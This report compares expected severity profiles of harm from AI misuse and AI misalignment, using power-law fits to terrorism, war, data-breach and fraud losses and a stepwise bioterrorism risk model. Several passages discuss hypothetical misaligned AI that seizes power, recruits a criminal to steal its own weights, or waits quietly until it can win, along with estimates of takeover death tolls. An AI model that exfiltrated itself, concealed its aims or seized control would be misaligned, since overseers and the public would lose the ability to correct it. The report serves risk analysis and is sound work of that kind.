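# How severe the harm from AI misuse and from AI misalignment is expected to be

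## What is being compared, and how to read a severity profile

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm in at least two ways. In misuse, people use it to hurt others, for example by breaking into a hospital's computers or designing a pathogen. In misalignment, an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Surveys of AI risk mostly treat the two separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists crime, cyberattacks and weapons under malicious use, and lists loss of human control under malfunctions, along with everyday unreliability.

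People who model these harms usually expect misuse to cause many small events and fewer large ones, with no gap in severity between them. They often expect misalignment to cause either minor failures or permanent loss of human control, with little in between.

If that contrast is right, the record of small and medium-sized misuse events is a rough guide to the large ones that have not happened yet, while years of minor misalignment failures are compatible with a wide range of probabilities of a total one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents (systems that act for a user with little supervision), does not draw the contrast. It counts loss of control over misaligned AI among the reasons insured losses in general could come to include rare, enormous ones, which puts misalignment on the same slope as other harms.

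### Severity, tails and clusters

A severity profile is a statement of how likely harmful events of each size are, from trivial ones up to extinction or permanent loss of control. It leaves out how often events happen. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on estimating the risks of advanced AI, separates the two with a model familiar to actuaries, in which the total loss up to time t is

L(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

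Here N(t) is the number of events so far, which arrive at random at a steady average rate, and each Z is the loss from one event, drawn independently from a single distribution G, the severity profile. Misuse could be a thousand times as frequent as misalignment and still have a milder severity profile. The assumption of independent draws suits a stream of fraud losses but not human extinction, at the top of the scale, because no one would be left to suffer a later loss.

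The most convenient way to write a severity profile is as an exceedance probability, P(X ≥ x), which is the chance that an event's size X is at least x. This probability never rises as x grows. In the simplest case that *Dark Speculation* considers, it falls exponentially. If the average event in that case killed 100 people, about one event in 22,000 would kill 1,000 or more, and an event with 10,000 deaths would in practice never happen.

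A heavy-tailed profile falls much more slowly. Its large events are rare but still frequent enough to account for much of the total expected harm. Perrier (2025) points out in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* that catastrophe modelling concentrates on these profiles. Insurers fear them because, once the tail is heavy enough, each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium to cover it, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

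The best-known heavy tail is the power law, in which the chance of harm of at least x is proportional to x to the power of minus alpha. A lower alpha means a heavier tail. Under a power law, the chance that harm grows by a given factor is the same whatever size it has already reached. With alpha at 1, a tenth of the events that reach 100 deaths also reach 1,000, and a tenth of those that reach a million also reach ten million. Statisticians have fitted power laws to deaths in terrorist attacks, which is one reason the power law is the default model for harm from misuse.

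A bimodal profile has two clusters of likely sizes with little probability between them. Airliner accidents are an example, and *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of posts on the web forum LessWrong, uses them as an analogy for AI. Most accidents kill nobody. Of the fatal ones, roughly half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill a third or half of the passengers.

### Two profiles that agree at a million deaths

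Profiles A and B are invented examples. Profile A is a power law that starts at one death, with alpha 0.5. Any event that its formula puts above 8 billion deaths counts as killing all 8 billion people alive. In profile B, 999 of every 1,000 events kill fewer than 100 people and the remaining one kills everyone.

| Deaths of at least | Chance in profile A | Chance in profile B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
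| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 8 billion | about 1 in 89,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

B is more dangerous than A, even though the chance of a million deaths is the same in both. Expected deaths per event are about 8 million in B, some 45 times the roughly 179,000 in A.

A and B are both heavy-tailed by the definition above, though they differ in the middle of the severity range. In A, events with at least a million deaths account for more than 99% of the expected deaths, and in B the single total event accounts for practically all of them.

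The escalation probability measures this. It is the chance that an event which has reached one size goes on to reach a stated larger size, and it equals the exceedance probability at the larger size divided by the exceedance probability at the smaller one. From a million deaths to 8 billion, it is about 1% in profile A and 100% in profile B. Much of the disagreement about AI is over this probability, that is, how likely the damage is to become total once a misuse event or a misaligned system has already done great damage.

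The same calculation can be applied to real forecasts. Levin's expectation for deaths from superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) is "sharply bimodal", with a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in captivity. The chance that it kills at least 1% is therefore 37%, and the escalation probability from there to near-total death is 29 divided by 37, or 78%. A power law with alpha 0.5 would give 10% for the same step.

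The calculation can also show that a forecaster's beliefs are inconsistent. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 6% chance of killing everyone in the next ten years and also accepts a power law with alpha 1.6 for the deaths. Under that law, an event ten times as large is only 2.5% as likely, so the chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity would have to be 239%, which is impossible. The forecaster has to give up one of the two beliefs, and keeping the 6% requires a severity profile that puts more probability on the highest death tolls than the power law does.

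An escalation probability can be 100% even when the chance of ever reaching the first size is tiny, because it measures only how likely harm is to grow once it has reached that size. A short record can also mislead. Someone who observed 100 events from profile A would almost certainly see several with more than 100 deaths, and so would know that large events occur, but someone who observed 100 events from profile B would have a 90% chance of seeing only small ones.

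### Deaths, money and control

This arithmetic requires a scale, and the choice of scale changes the answer. Suppose AI systems take over, meaning that they gain control over human affairs that people cannot reverse, but nobody dies. This takeover would rank below any fatal accident if severity is measured in deaths, but would be as bad as an event can be if it is measured in loss of human control, and it has no obvious value in money.

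In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation. That combines a 25% chance of extinction with an average death toll of about 35% in the remaining cases. The seizure itself might kill most people or almost no one. Many of the other deaths would come later, as AI-run industry spread over the planet and the AIs had too little motive to spare its inhabitants. All of these takeovers therefore rank at the very top of the control scale, even though their death tolls range from near zero to everyone.

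Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. Levin's forecast implies that about 89% of people would be expected to die after a takeover. The estimates also depend on what is counted, because Greenblatt includes drastic changes to a person's mind without consent as deaths, and counts extinction if it follows within 300 years of the takeover.

Conversely, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observed that losing control of an AI system would not necessarily be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

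Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety group Apollo Research, measured severity in money. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of lost control, and could put a price on 12, from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Four of the 12 were human extinction. The other eight included infrastructure failures, engineered pandemics and a large war, so the literature on loss of control does include outcomes of intermediate severity. The scenarios don't show how likely those outcomes are, because writers chose them and they come without frequencies. Extinction may also be overrepresented among the 12 because each scenario needed a price, and Stix and colleagues note that extinction is unusually straightforward to calculate. They left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, so their chart omits the bloodless takeover, which contributes a lot to misalignment's upper cluster.

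A fourth option is to grade events by whether humanity could recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects around 10% of the world's population and recovery remains possible. Its existential level includes extinction, permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. On that scale, the bloodless takeover again ranks at the top, along with a human dictator who used AI to gain power.

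Some of the usual contrast between misuse and misalignment may therefore come from the units. Researchers tend to measure harm from misuse in deaths or dollars, which can take any value, and harm from misalignment by whether people keep control. Since the answer to that question is nearly yes or no, it almost guarantees two clusters of outcomes. A fair comparison has to use the same scale for both.

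### Whether the two categories can be told apart

Comparing two profiles also assumes that events can be sorted into misuse and misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people across most mental work. It sorts risks by which party is the adversary. In misuse, the user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. The plan adds mistakes, where the system does not realise that it is causing harm, and structural risks, where no single party is at fault. Shah, Irpan and colleagues warn that these areas overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained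 model.

The structural category goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), who objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that people who talk about misuse and accidents consider only the last link in a causal chain. They give the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off emergency braking because they feared a jumpy car would look bad while a new chief executive was considering the project's future.

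AI safety researcher David Krueger takes this further in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He argues that most existential risk ("x-risk") from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change. He thinks calling a disaster an accident excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests that someone intended it, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects the cause to be people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a large private benefit.

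Several researchers replied that the distinction was sound but the words for it were poorly chosen. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind plan, noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes wanted some way to separate an AGI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. Rob Bensinger thought the same distinction could settle mixed cases. He would count a would-be dictator's failure to align an AI as an accident, because what the dictator wanted made no difference to what happened. But Byrnes conceded that a war in which each side's AGI does as its generals ask, and humanity dies in the crossfire, fits neither category.

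Much of that dispute is about blame, which doesn't affect how many people die. Katja Grace's objection is more fundamental because it concerns whose values an outcome expresses. She imagines Bob, who can save his struggling business by adopting an AI strategist. Bob suspects that if everyone does this, such systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he adopts it anyway. When the machines eventually devote the universe's resources to propping up 21st-century companies, the result serves the machines' odd values. But it happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, so it required both a misuser and a misaligned system. Grace regards this as a natural way for an economy to lose its future.

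Richard Ngo, in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Once AI systems are agents, misusing one means telling it to do something harmful on its own, and everything after the instruction looks much like misalignment. Ngo would instead speak of "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately, whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. This is the most serious of the objections to comparing severity. If misuse and misalignment differ only in the opening instruction, their severity profiles should differ only as far as that instruction matters. It might matter a good deal if, for instance, a misaligned system has reason to stay quiet until it can win, though a patient human conspirator could have the same reason.

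There is still a practical reason to keep separate terms for misuse and misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI do what its operators want plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because the operators may want terrible things. Weighing that added risk against any reduction in misalignment risk requires a separate estimate of each.

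As a working rule, this report sorts each event by who intended the harm. It is misuse if a person or group intended the harm and used AI to cause it, whether they are a customer, a thief or the developer. (DeepMind's wording requires that the developer object, so it would not count a developer's own coup as misuse.) It is misalignment if no person intended the harm and an AI system caused it while pursuing an aim that its developers and users did not intend. Honest errors and purely structural harms are neither. If a terrorist uses AI to make a pathogen that spreads further than the terrorist wished, the harm is still misuse, because the AI did what the terrorist asked.

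That settles the case of Bensinger's dictator, which belongs under misalignment because the AI did not do as asked. Bob's case belongs there too because he did not want the result, though less clearly, since he foresaw it. The crossfire war remains unclear because each side intended to kill, but neither intended anything close to the total number of deaths. The case of a misaligned system with a criminal accomplice is also unclear, because the human and the machine both intend harm but may intend different harms.

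Sorting by intent also tilts the comparison slightly. Hardly anyone wants human extinction, so misuse will include few deliberate extinctions, and most of the extinctions it does include will result from attacks that went further than the attackers intended. The misuse profile has little at its most severe end partly because of how misuse is defined.

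## What past terrorism, war, cyberattack and fraud losses show

The case for modelling AI misuse as a continuum rests mostly on deliberate harm from before people had AI. Terrorist attacks, wars and data breaches range from trivial to enormous, and the large ones look statistically like rarer versions of the small ones. If AI mainly gives more people better tools for the same kinds of harm, the severity of its misuse should follow a similar distribution.

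Most studies of these records publish the exponent for the chance of exactly x deaths. Alpha, the exponent for the chance of at least x deaths, is one lower, so a published exponent of 2.38 corresponds to an alpha of 1.38.

### Terrorist attacks since 1968

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, analysed a database of more than 28,000 terrorist attacks from 1968 to June 2006. Of these, 9,101 killed someone. The average fatal attack killed about four people, and the worst, the September 11, 2001 attack on New York, killed 2,749.

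Clauset and colleagues fitted the power law by maximum likelihood, which means they chose the exponent that made the observed death tolls most probable. The traditional method, drawing the best straight line through sizes and frequencies plotted on logarithmic scales, gives biased results. The fit covered only the 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths, since real data usually follow a power law only above some minimum size. It gave an alpha of 1.38, with a standard error of 0.06. At that alpha, about one in 24 attacks that kill at least 12 people kills at least 120, and about one in 24 of those kills at least 1,200.

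The power law held for every type of weapon and for both rich and poor countries, though alpha varied. For deaths and injuries combined, alpha was 1.02 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD and 1.51 elsewhere. Attacks were rarer in the OECD, but the lower alpha means a larger share of them were severe. The political and economic factors that predict how many attacks a country suffers were almost useless for predicting how deadly those attacks would be. A regression model built on those factors never predicted as many as ten deaths in one attack.

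Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used data on 13,274 fatal attacks from 1968 to 2007 to test the common view that September 11 was an outlier that fit no statistical pattern. They removed the New York attack from the data, fitted a curve to the remaining large attacks, and calculated the chance that a record of that length would include at least one attack as deadly. To allow for the small number of large attacks, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data.

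Clauset and Woodard also tried two alternatives to the power law. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. A stretched exponential falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential. Both eventually fall faster than any power law. The 2007 paper had rejected the lognormal, but Clauset and Woodard found all three distributions plausible for the large attacks. The table gives their estimates of the chance of at least one attack of September 11 size, for the historical period and for 2012 to 2021 under three assumptions about the number of fatal attacks a year.

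| Curve | 1968–2007 (90% interval) | 400 attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% (20–41%) | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% (12–27%) | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Lognormal | 11% (6–17%) | 4% | 19% | 64% |

When the analysts estimated the power law's minimum size from the data, the historical estimate rose to 35%, with an interval from 18% to 67%. An attack of this size was therefore not extremely unlikely under any of the curves. But the estimates differ threefold, even though the analysts had data on thousands of attacks and were extrapolating to one only five or six times as deadly as the next largest. The choice of curve would change the estimate far more for an attack that kills millions.

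### Why attacks of every size might occur

A good fit doesn't explain why death tolls follow a power law. Without an explanation, it is hard to know whether they would still follow one once attackers have AI. Researchers have proposed two mechanisms.

Clauset and Wiegel (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, worked out the mathematics of the first, which generalises a model by Neil Johnson and colleagues. In the model, a large, fixed pool of radicalised people forms cells. Any two cells can merge, and larger cells are more likely to. Any cell can also break up into individuals. Cells of all sizes are equally likely to attack at any moment, and the number of deaths in an attack is proportional to the number of people in the cell.

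Eventually merging and falling apart balance out. In that steady state the number of cells with k members is proportional to

k^(−a − 3/2)

where a measures how strongly size affects merging. Clauset and Wiegel set a at about 1, because the number of possible personal ties between two cells is the product of their sizes. That makes the exponent 5/2, or an alpha of 1.5, close to the value in the terrorism data. The way in which cells fall apart has no effect on the result, because in a large pool the merging terms in the equations dwarf the term for disintegration. It follows that breaking up cells may not make attacks less severe in the long run, unless the authorities also shrink the pool or make it harder for cells to combine.

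Clauset and Wiegel call their assumptions "strong and possibly unrealistic", and nobody had tested them systematically. For example, large cells may attack more often than small ones, and a cell that merges with another risks exposing itself to the police. AI would especially weaken the assumption that deaths are proportional to membership. If one person with an AI system could do the work of twenty specialists, the size of a cell would no longer determine the size of its attacks.

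The second mechanism, from the terrorism study by Clauset and colleagues, is a competition between terrorists and the state. The longer a group plans, the deadlier its attack could be, but the more likely it is that the authorities stop the plot or the group gives up. Suppose that the potential death toll doubles with each month of planning, and that half of the surviving plots fail each month. An attack twice as deadly is then half as likely, which is a power law with alpha 1. More generally, alpha is the rate at which plots fail divided by the rate at which planning increases the toll. If the state has a slight advantage, alpha is a little above 1, roughly as in the data. Clauset and colleagues acknowledge that this too is a toy model, but it shows how AI could change alpha by helping terrorists plan deadlier attacks faster or helping the authorities stop plots sooner.

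### Wars, and averages with no limit

Wars have a heavier tail than terrorist attacks. The 51 largest wars between states from 1823 to 2003 fit a power law with an alpha of 0.53, according to *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). At that alpha, a war that reaches a given size has about a 30% chance of reaching ten times that size, compared with 4% for a terrorist attack.

To study how some wars get so large, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, compared each year's battle deaths in the wars of 1946 to 2008 with the previous year's. In civil wars, fighting held steady in 44% of cases, though partly because the database often spreads a war's deaths evenly over its years. A tenfold or hundredfold rise was about as likely as an equally large fall. Simulated wars that grew and shrank by these random factors matched the historical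 range of sizes, while simulations without escalation produced too few large wars.

The study also found that very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, which limited their size, whereas wars between states carried a continuing risk of escalation. The evidence on interstate wars is thin, since only 18 in the data lasted more than a year. Still, the civil wars illustrate how the severity of one kind of violence can vary continuously even if the violence becomes less likely to escalate once it is very large.

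The exponent also depends on what counts as one event. Individual clashes within a war have an alpha of around 1.5, similar to terrorist attacks, while whole wars have an alpha of about 0.5 to 0.7. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) showed that the two are compatible by simulating clashes with the higher alpha and adding them up into wars, which had the lower one. AI-assisted attacks could likewise look much more heavy-tailed if a criminal group's year of attacks is counted as one campaign rather than as a hundred separate incidents.

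When alpha is 1 or less, the average event size is infinite unless there is a limit on how large events can get. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the harm by 10 and divides the probability by 10 to the power of alpha. With alpha at 1.38, each increase adds less than half as much to the average as the one before, so the total stays finite. With alpha at 1, each increase adds the same amount, and with alpha at 0.5, each adds about three times as much as the last, so without a maximum size the total grows forever.

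With a cap, the average is finite but depends on where the cap is. For a power law that starts at 1 and counts everything above a cap H as H, the average is

1 + (H^(1 − α) − 1) / (1 − α)

for any alpha other than 1. Profile A, the invented power law with alpha 0.5 and a cap of 8 billion deaths, gets its average of 179,000 from this formula. *Epidemics are 98% Below Average*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives a more extreme case. It takes a power law for yearly infections from a disease, with an alpha of 0.25, and extends it to a population of ten billion. In half of all years the disease infects 16 people or fewer, but the average is 42 million a year. Anyone who estimated that average from a few ordinary decades would almost certainly be far too low.

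Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found the same problem in real data. They collected 565 conflicts from the last 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 casualties, and the tail was so heavy that the average appeared to be infinite. It can't be, because no war can kill more people than exist. Their solution was to transform each death toll Y into

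φ(Y) = L − H log((H − Y) / (H − L))

where L is the smallest toll they counted and H is the world's population. This hardly changes the toll of an ordinary war, but it stretches tolls close to H towards infinity. They could then fit a tail with no upper limit and convert the result back. The average came out at least 1.5 times as high as the plain average of the recorded wars. The method still has to assume that the same curve continues up to the cap, since no conflict in the data killed more than 19% of humanity.

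### Extrapolating biological attacks to extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, extended a power law for attacks all the way to human extinction, in what they call a "naive power law extrapolation". They took an alpha of 0.5 for biological and chemical terrorism from the earlier literature. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then

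(5,000,000,000)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014

"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" (2017) estimates the annual risk of extinction from bioterrorism at 1.4 in a million. It extrapolates from the death tolls of past attacks to a 14 in a million chance that any one attack would kill more than 5 billion people. It then assumes one attack a year, roughly the historical rate of biological incidents, and that 10% of attacks this large would end in extinction, for example because society broke down afterwards.

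They did a similar calculation for war, assuming an alpha of 0.41 and a new war every two years. About one war in 10,000 would then kill more than 5 billion people. If biological weapons caused the deaths in 10% of those wars, and 10% of those biological wars ended in extinction, the annual risk of extinction from biological warfare would be about 5 in 10 million.

The figure for terrorism uses an alpha of 0.5, which Clauset and colleagues estimated from only 19 attacks, with a standard error of 0.2. Lowering alpha by one standard error raises the chance of more than 5 billion deaths from 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 800, while raising it by one standard error reduces the chance to 1 in 6 million. With the alpha of 1.38 for terrorism in general, the same formula gives about 4 in 100 trillion.

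The data on the 19 attacks also don't measure only deaths from biological weapons, because they include chemical attacks and count the injured along with the dead. The largest is the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, listed with about 5,000 casualties, a number that Clauset and colleagues describe as erroneously high. *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* points out that the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. The rate of one attack a year also includes hoaxes and attacks that hurt nobody. A review that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite lists 66 biological crimes and terrorist incidents, of which at most two killed anyone. Their formula for deaths starts at one death, so the rate should count only fatal attacks, which would cut their estimate more than tenfold.

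The extrapolation also extends to five billion deaths, a million times the largest casualty count in the data. The model of merging cells does not support extrapolating that far, because it ties deaths to the number of attackers, whereas deaths from a contagious pathogen depend on how it spreads.

The formula also doesn't limit deaths to the number of people alive. Of the attacks it puts above 5 billion deaths, 79% would kill more than the world's 8 billion people. If those attacks count as killing everyone, far more than the assumed 10% of attacks above 5 billion deaths would end in extinction. If they can't happen, the curve must bend downwards somewhere before 8 billion, and the estimate is too high.

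The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) is more dismissive. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, he writes that power-law estimates of existential risk from biology face "substantial difficulties" and that Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer little credible support for theirs. Much of his case rests on biology and engineering, which he thinks make a civilisation-ending pathogen extremely hard to produce. The Soviet bioweapons programme employed 9,000 scientists but, according to a weapons expert he quotes, never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. If he is right, making an attack more severe gets harder near the top of the scale, and a single power law will overstate the existential risk.

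Thorstad mainly argues against the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 by 2100. Extrapolating the power law gives terrorism a risk of about 1 in 9,000 over 80 years, which is about 300 times lower. So even someone who accepts the power law needs another argument to reach Ord's estimate.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie say their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Their other two methods, a survey and a model of risky laboratory research, gave annual risks from 1.6 in 100 million to about 2 in 10,000. But they also consider the extrapolation conservative, because past attacks don't reflect the spread of advanced biotechnology. This is a fair point, since the attackers in the record could not make a pandemic pathogen, and their attacks are therefore weak evidence about what people who could make one would do,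 with or without AI. The figure of 1.4 in a million is best treated as an illustration of what an alpha of 0.5 would imply.

### Data breaches, cyberattacks and fraud

There are more recorded cases of digital crime than of biological attack, at least for stolen data. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found that the number of personal records lost per incident followed a power law with an alpha of about 0.7. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy*, looked at breaches of more than 50,000 records and found an even heavier tail, with alpha falling from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. A power law with an alpha that low has an infinite average, so they added a cap, which they put at about 200 million records.

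Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, read similar data differently. They found that a lognormal described American breaches of all sizes well, and found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches over a decade. They attributed the apparent increase to the occasional huge breaches that any heavy-tailed distribution produces. As with terrorism, it is hard to tell whether a power law or a lognormal fits better, and the choice matters most for events larger than any on record.

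The number of stolen records is a poor measure of damage because many are never used. Romanosky (2016) estimated in *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* that a typical cyber incident cost the affected firm less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its annual revenue. But the US government put the damage from NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers released in 2017, at about $10 billion. Because extreme losses differ so much from everyday ones, Eling and Wirfs (2019) modelled the two separately in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, using a heavy-tailed distribution for the extremes.

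The evidence on fraud is weaker. Surveys of victims are unreliable because a few very large reported losses can dominate the estimate. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, calculated that one person in a survey of 1,000 who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Banks keep better records, though they usually pool fraud with errors, lawsuits and other operational losses. Moscadelli (2004), in *The modelling of operational risk*, analysed such losses from 89 banks, and the distributions he fitted to the largest losses had infinite means in six of eight lines of business.

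Those averages can't really be infinite either, because a thief can't take more than the victims own or can borrow. This limit is low for a scam on one household, but higher for a scheme that draws on the assets of many victims. Bernard Madoff's scheme had about $65 billion of fictitious balances on its books when it collapsed in 2008. Fraud losses are therefore heavy-tailed up to a limit that depends on how many victims one operation can reach.

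### The number of attacks, the exponent and the cap

AI could increase the number of attacks, which would multiply the expected harm from attacks of every size. In Clauset and Woodard's forecasts, going from 400 to 2,000 fatal attacks a year raises the chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 within a decade from 12% to 46% under the power-law model. AI could also make every attack deadlier by the same factor, which would have a similar effect on the number of very large attacks. With alpha at 1.38, doubling every death toll would produce 2.6 times as many attacks above any given large size.

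AI could also lower the exponent, alpha, if it helps more with large attacks than with small ones. In the planning model, if AI made the potential death toll quadruple each month instead of doubling, and half of the plots still failed each month, alpha would fall from 1 to 0.5. AI that helped the police find plots sooner would raise it. Small changes in alpha have large effects when the tail is already heavy. In profile A, lowering alpha from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the average death toll about eightfold and makes the death of everyone about ten times as likely.

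The third possibility is that AI raises the cap. It might let one fraud ring reach millions of households at once, or give a small group a weapon that only a state could build before. The effect on the average depends on alpha. Raising the cap from 8 million deaths to 8 billion multiplies the average by about 32 if alpha is 0.5, but raises it by less than 1% if alpha is 1.38.

Monitoring would detect these changes at very different speeds. A jump in the number of attacks would be obvious within a year or two. A change in the exponent would take much longer to confirm, because estimating alpha to within 0.06 took data on 547 large attacks over 38 years. A higher cap might go undetected until an event exceeded the old one. When Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette estimated that the largest possible breach was about 200 million records, hackers had already stolen data on all 3 billion Yahoo accounts.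 The theft happened in 2013, but Yahoo did not disclose the full number until 2017.

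## Step-by-step risk models and trials of AI-assisted attacks

Nobody has yet deliberately started an epidemic with an engineered virus, so analysts have no past losses to extrapolate from. Instead, they divide such an attack into steps, estimate the chance that an attacker completes each one, and multiply those chances. Much of this is guesswork, but it shows which steps AI would have to make easier, and experiments can test some of those steps separately.

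### From capable people to deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled one scenario, in which a lone attacker or a group of up to five people engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

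A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment. L is the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory, O is the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles such as the police, and R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, and D is the average number of deaths if it does.

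Righetti estimates the first four numbers separately for three groups. The figure after an arrow is his estimate for a future in which AI gives attackers substantial help. The last row follows from the others.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
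| Would get past other obstacles (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Share of total risk | 74% → 21% | 19% → 60% | 6% → 18% |

(Righetti's own tables label the third row as the share who would be stopped, but his totals only work if it is the share who succeed.)

Righetti defines the future with AI by two hypothetical test results. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. In the second, AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. Righetti assumes that AI this good would also help PhDs, and that more people would try once they knew their chances had improved. He does not change the third row because the help with planning is roughly offset by the lower ability of the additional people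 who reach that stage.

He puts E at 20% and D at 2.5 million deaths in both cases. The number of people who could engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold because most newcomers are less inclined to try than the PhDs. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) then gave their own estimates. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

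| | Righetti, baseline | Righetti, with AI | Reviewers, baseline | Reviewers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's numbers in it, and some disagreed so much that their 90% intervals for the same quantity did not overlap. Taken separately, the six experts expected a much smaller rise in deaths, from 5,000 to 7,000 a year.

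The central figures for deaths are also lower than the expected values. Multiplying a 0.15% chance by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, but Righetti's figure is 2,000 because it is the median of his simulations, and the mean of such a skewed distribution is well above its median. If the simulated values are roughly lognormal, the published ranges imply means about four times as high as the medians, or around 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and nearly 60,000 with AI.

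Righetti also changed the estimates for graduates, first separately and then together. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when only their laboratory success rate rose to 10%, and below 33,000 when only the share who would attempt an attack rose to one in a million. Raising both pushed expected deaths above 100,000. An analyst who measures AI's effect on skill but not on motivation could therefore miss most of the added risk.

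### A gap between failure and epidemic

The baseline figures imply that about 2.6 people a year try to make such a virus, if people who can't make one are as likely to try as people who can. About one attempt in 330 ends with a release, and about one in 1,600 ends with an epidemic, which kills 2.5 million people on average. AI help raises those odds to about one in 90 and one in 460.

Righetti's model gives a very different pattern from the terrorism data, in which attacks become steadily rarer as the death toll rises. Under a power law with alpha 1.38, the value for terrorist attacks in general, about three in a million attacks that kill anyone would kill at least 10,000 people. Even with alpha at 0.5, only 1% would. In Righetti's model, 20% of all releases do, even counting those that kill nobody. A contagious virus can kill that many because it can spread without further effort from the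 attacker. If each infected person infects more than one other on average, the outbreak can keep growing, and otherwise it dies out. At least one form of misuse therefore has a gap between small and very large harms, a pattern that is supposed to distinguish misalignment.

Part of the gap arises because the model counts every release that causes fewer than 10,000 deaths as harmless. Some real releases would kill people but stay below that threshold, such as an outbreak that kills 300 people before doctors contain it.

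Above the gap, outcomes are spread along a heavy tail rather than clustered at total loss. Righetti assumes that deaths in an epidemic follow a power law that steepens after about a million. Most of the sources he compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million lowers the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The forecasters he surveyed, especially the subject experts, thought epidemics that large were much less likely than the historical data suggest. The average therefore depends heavily on the part of the tail with the least evidence, as it did for wars.

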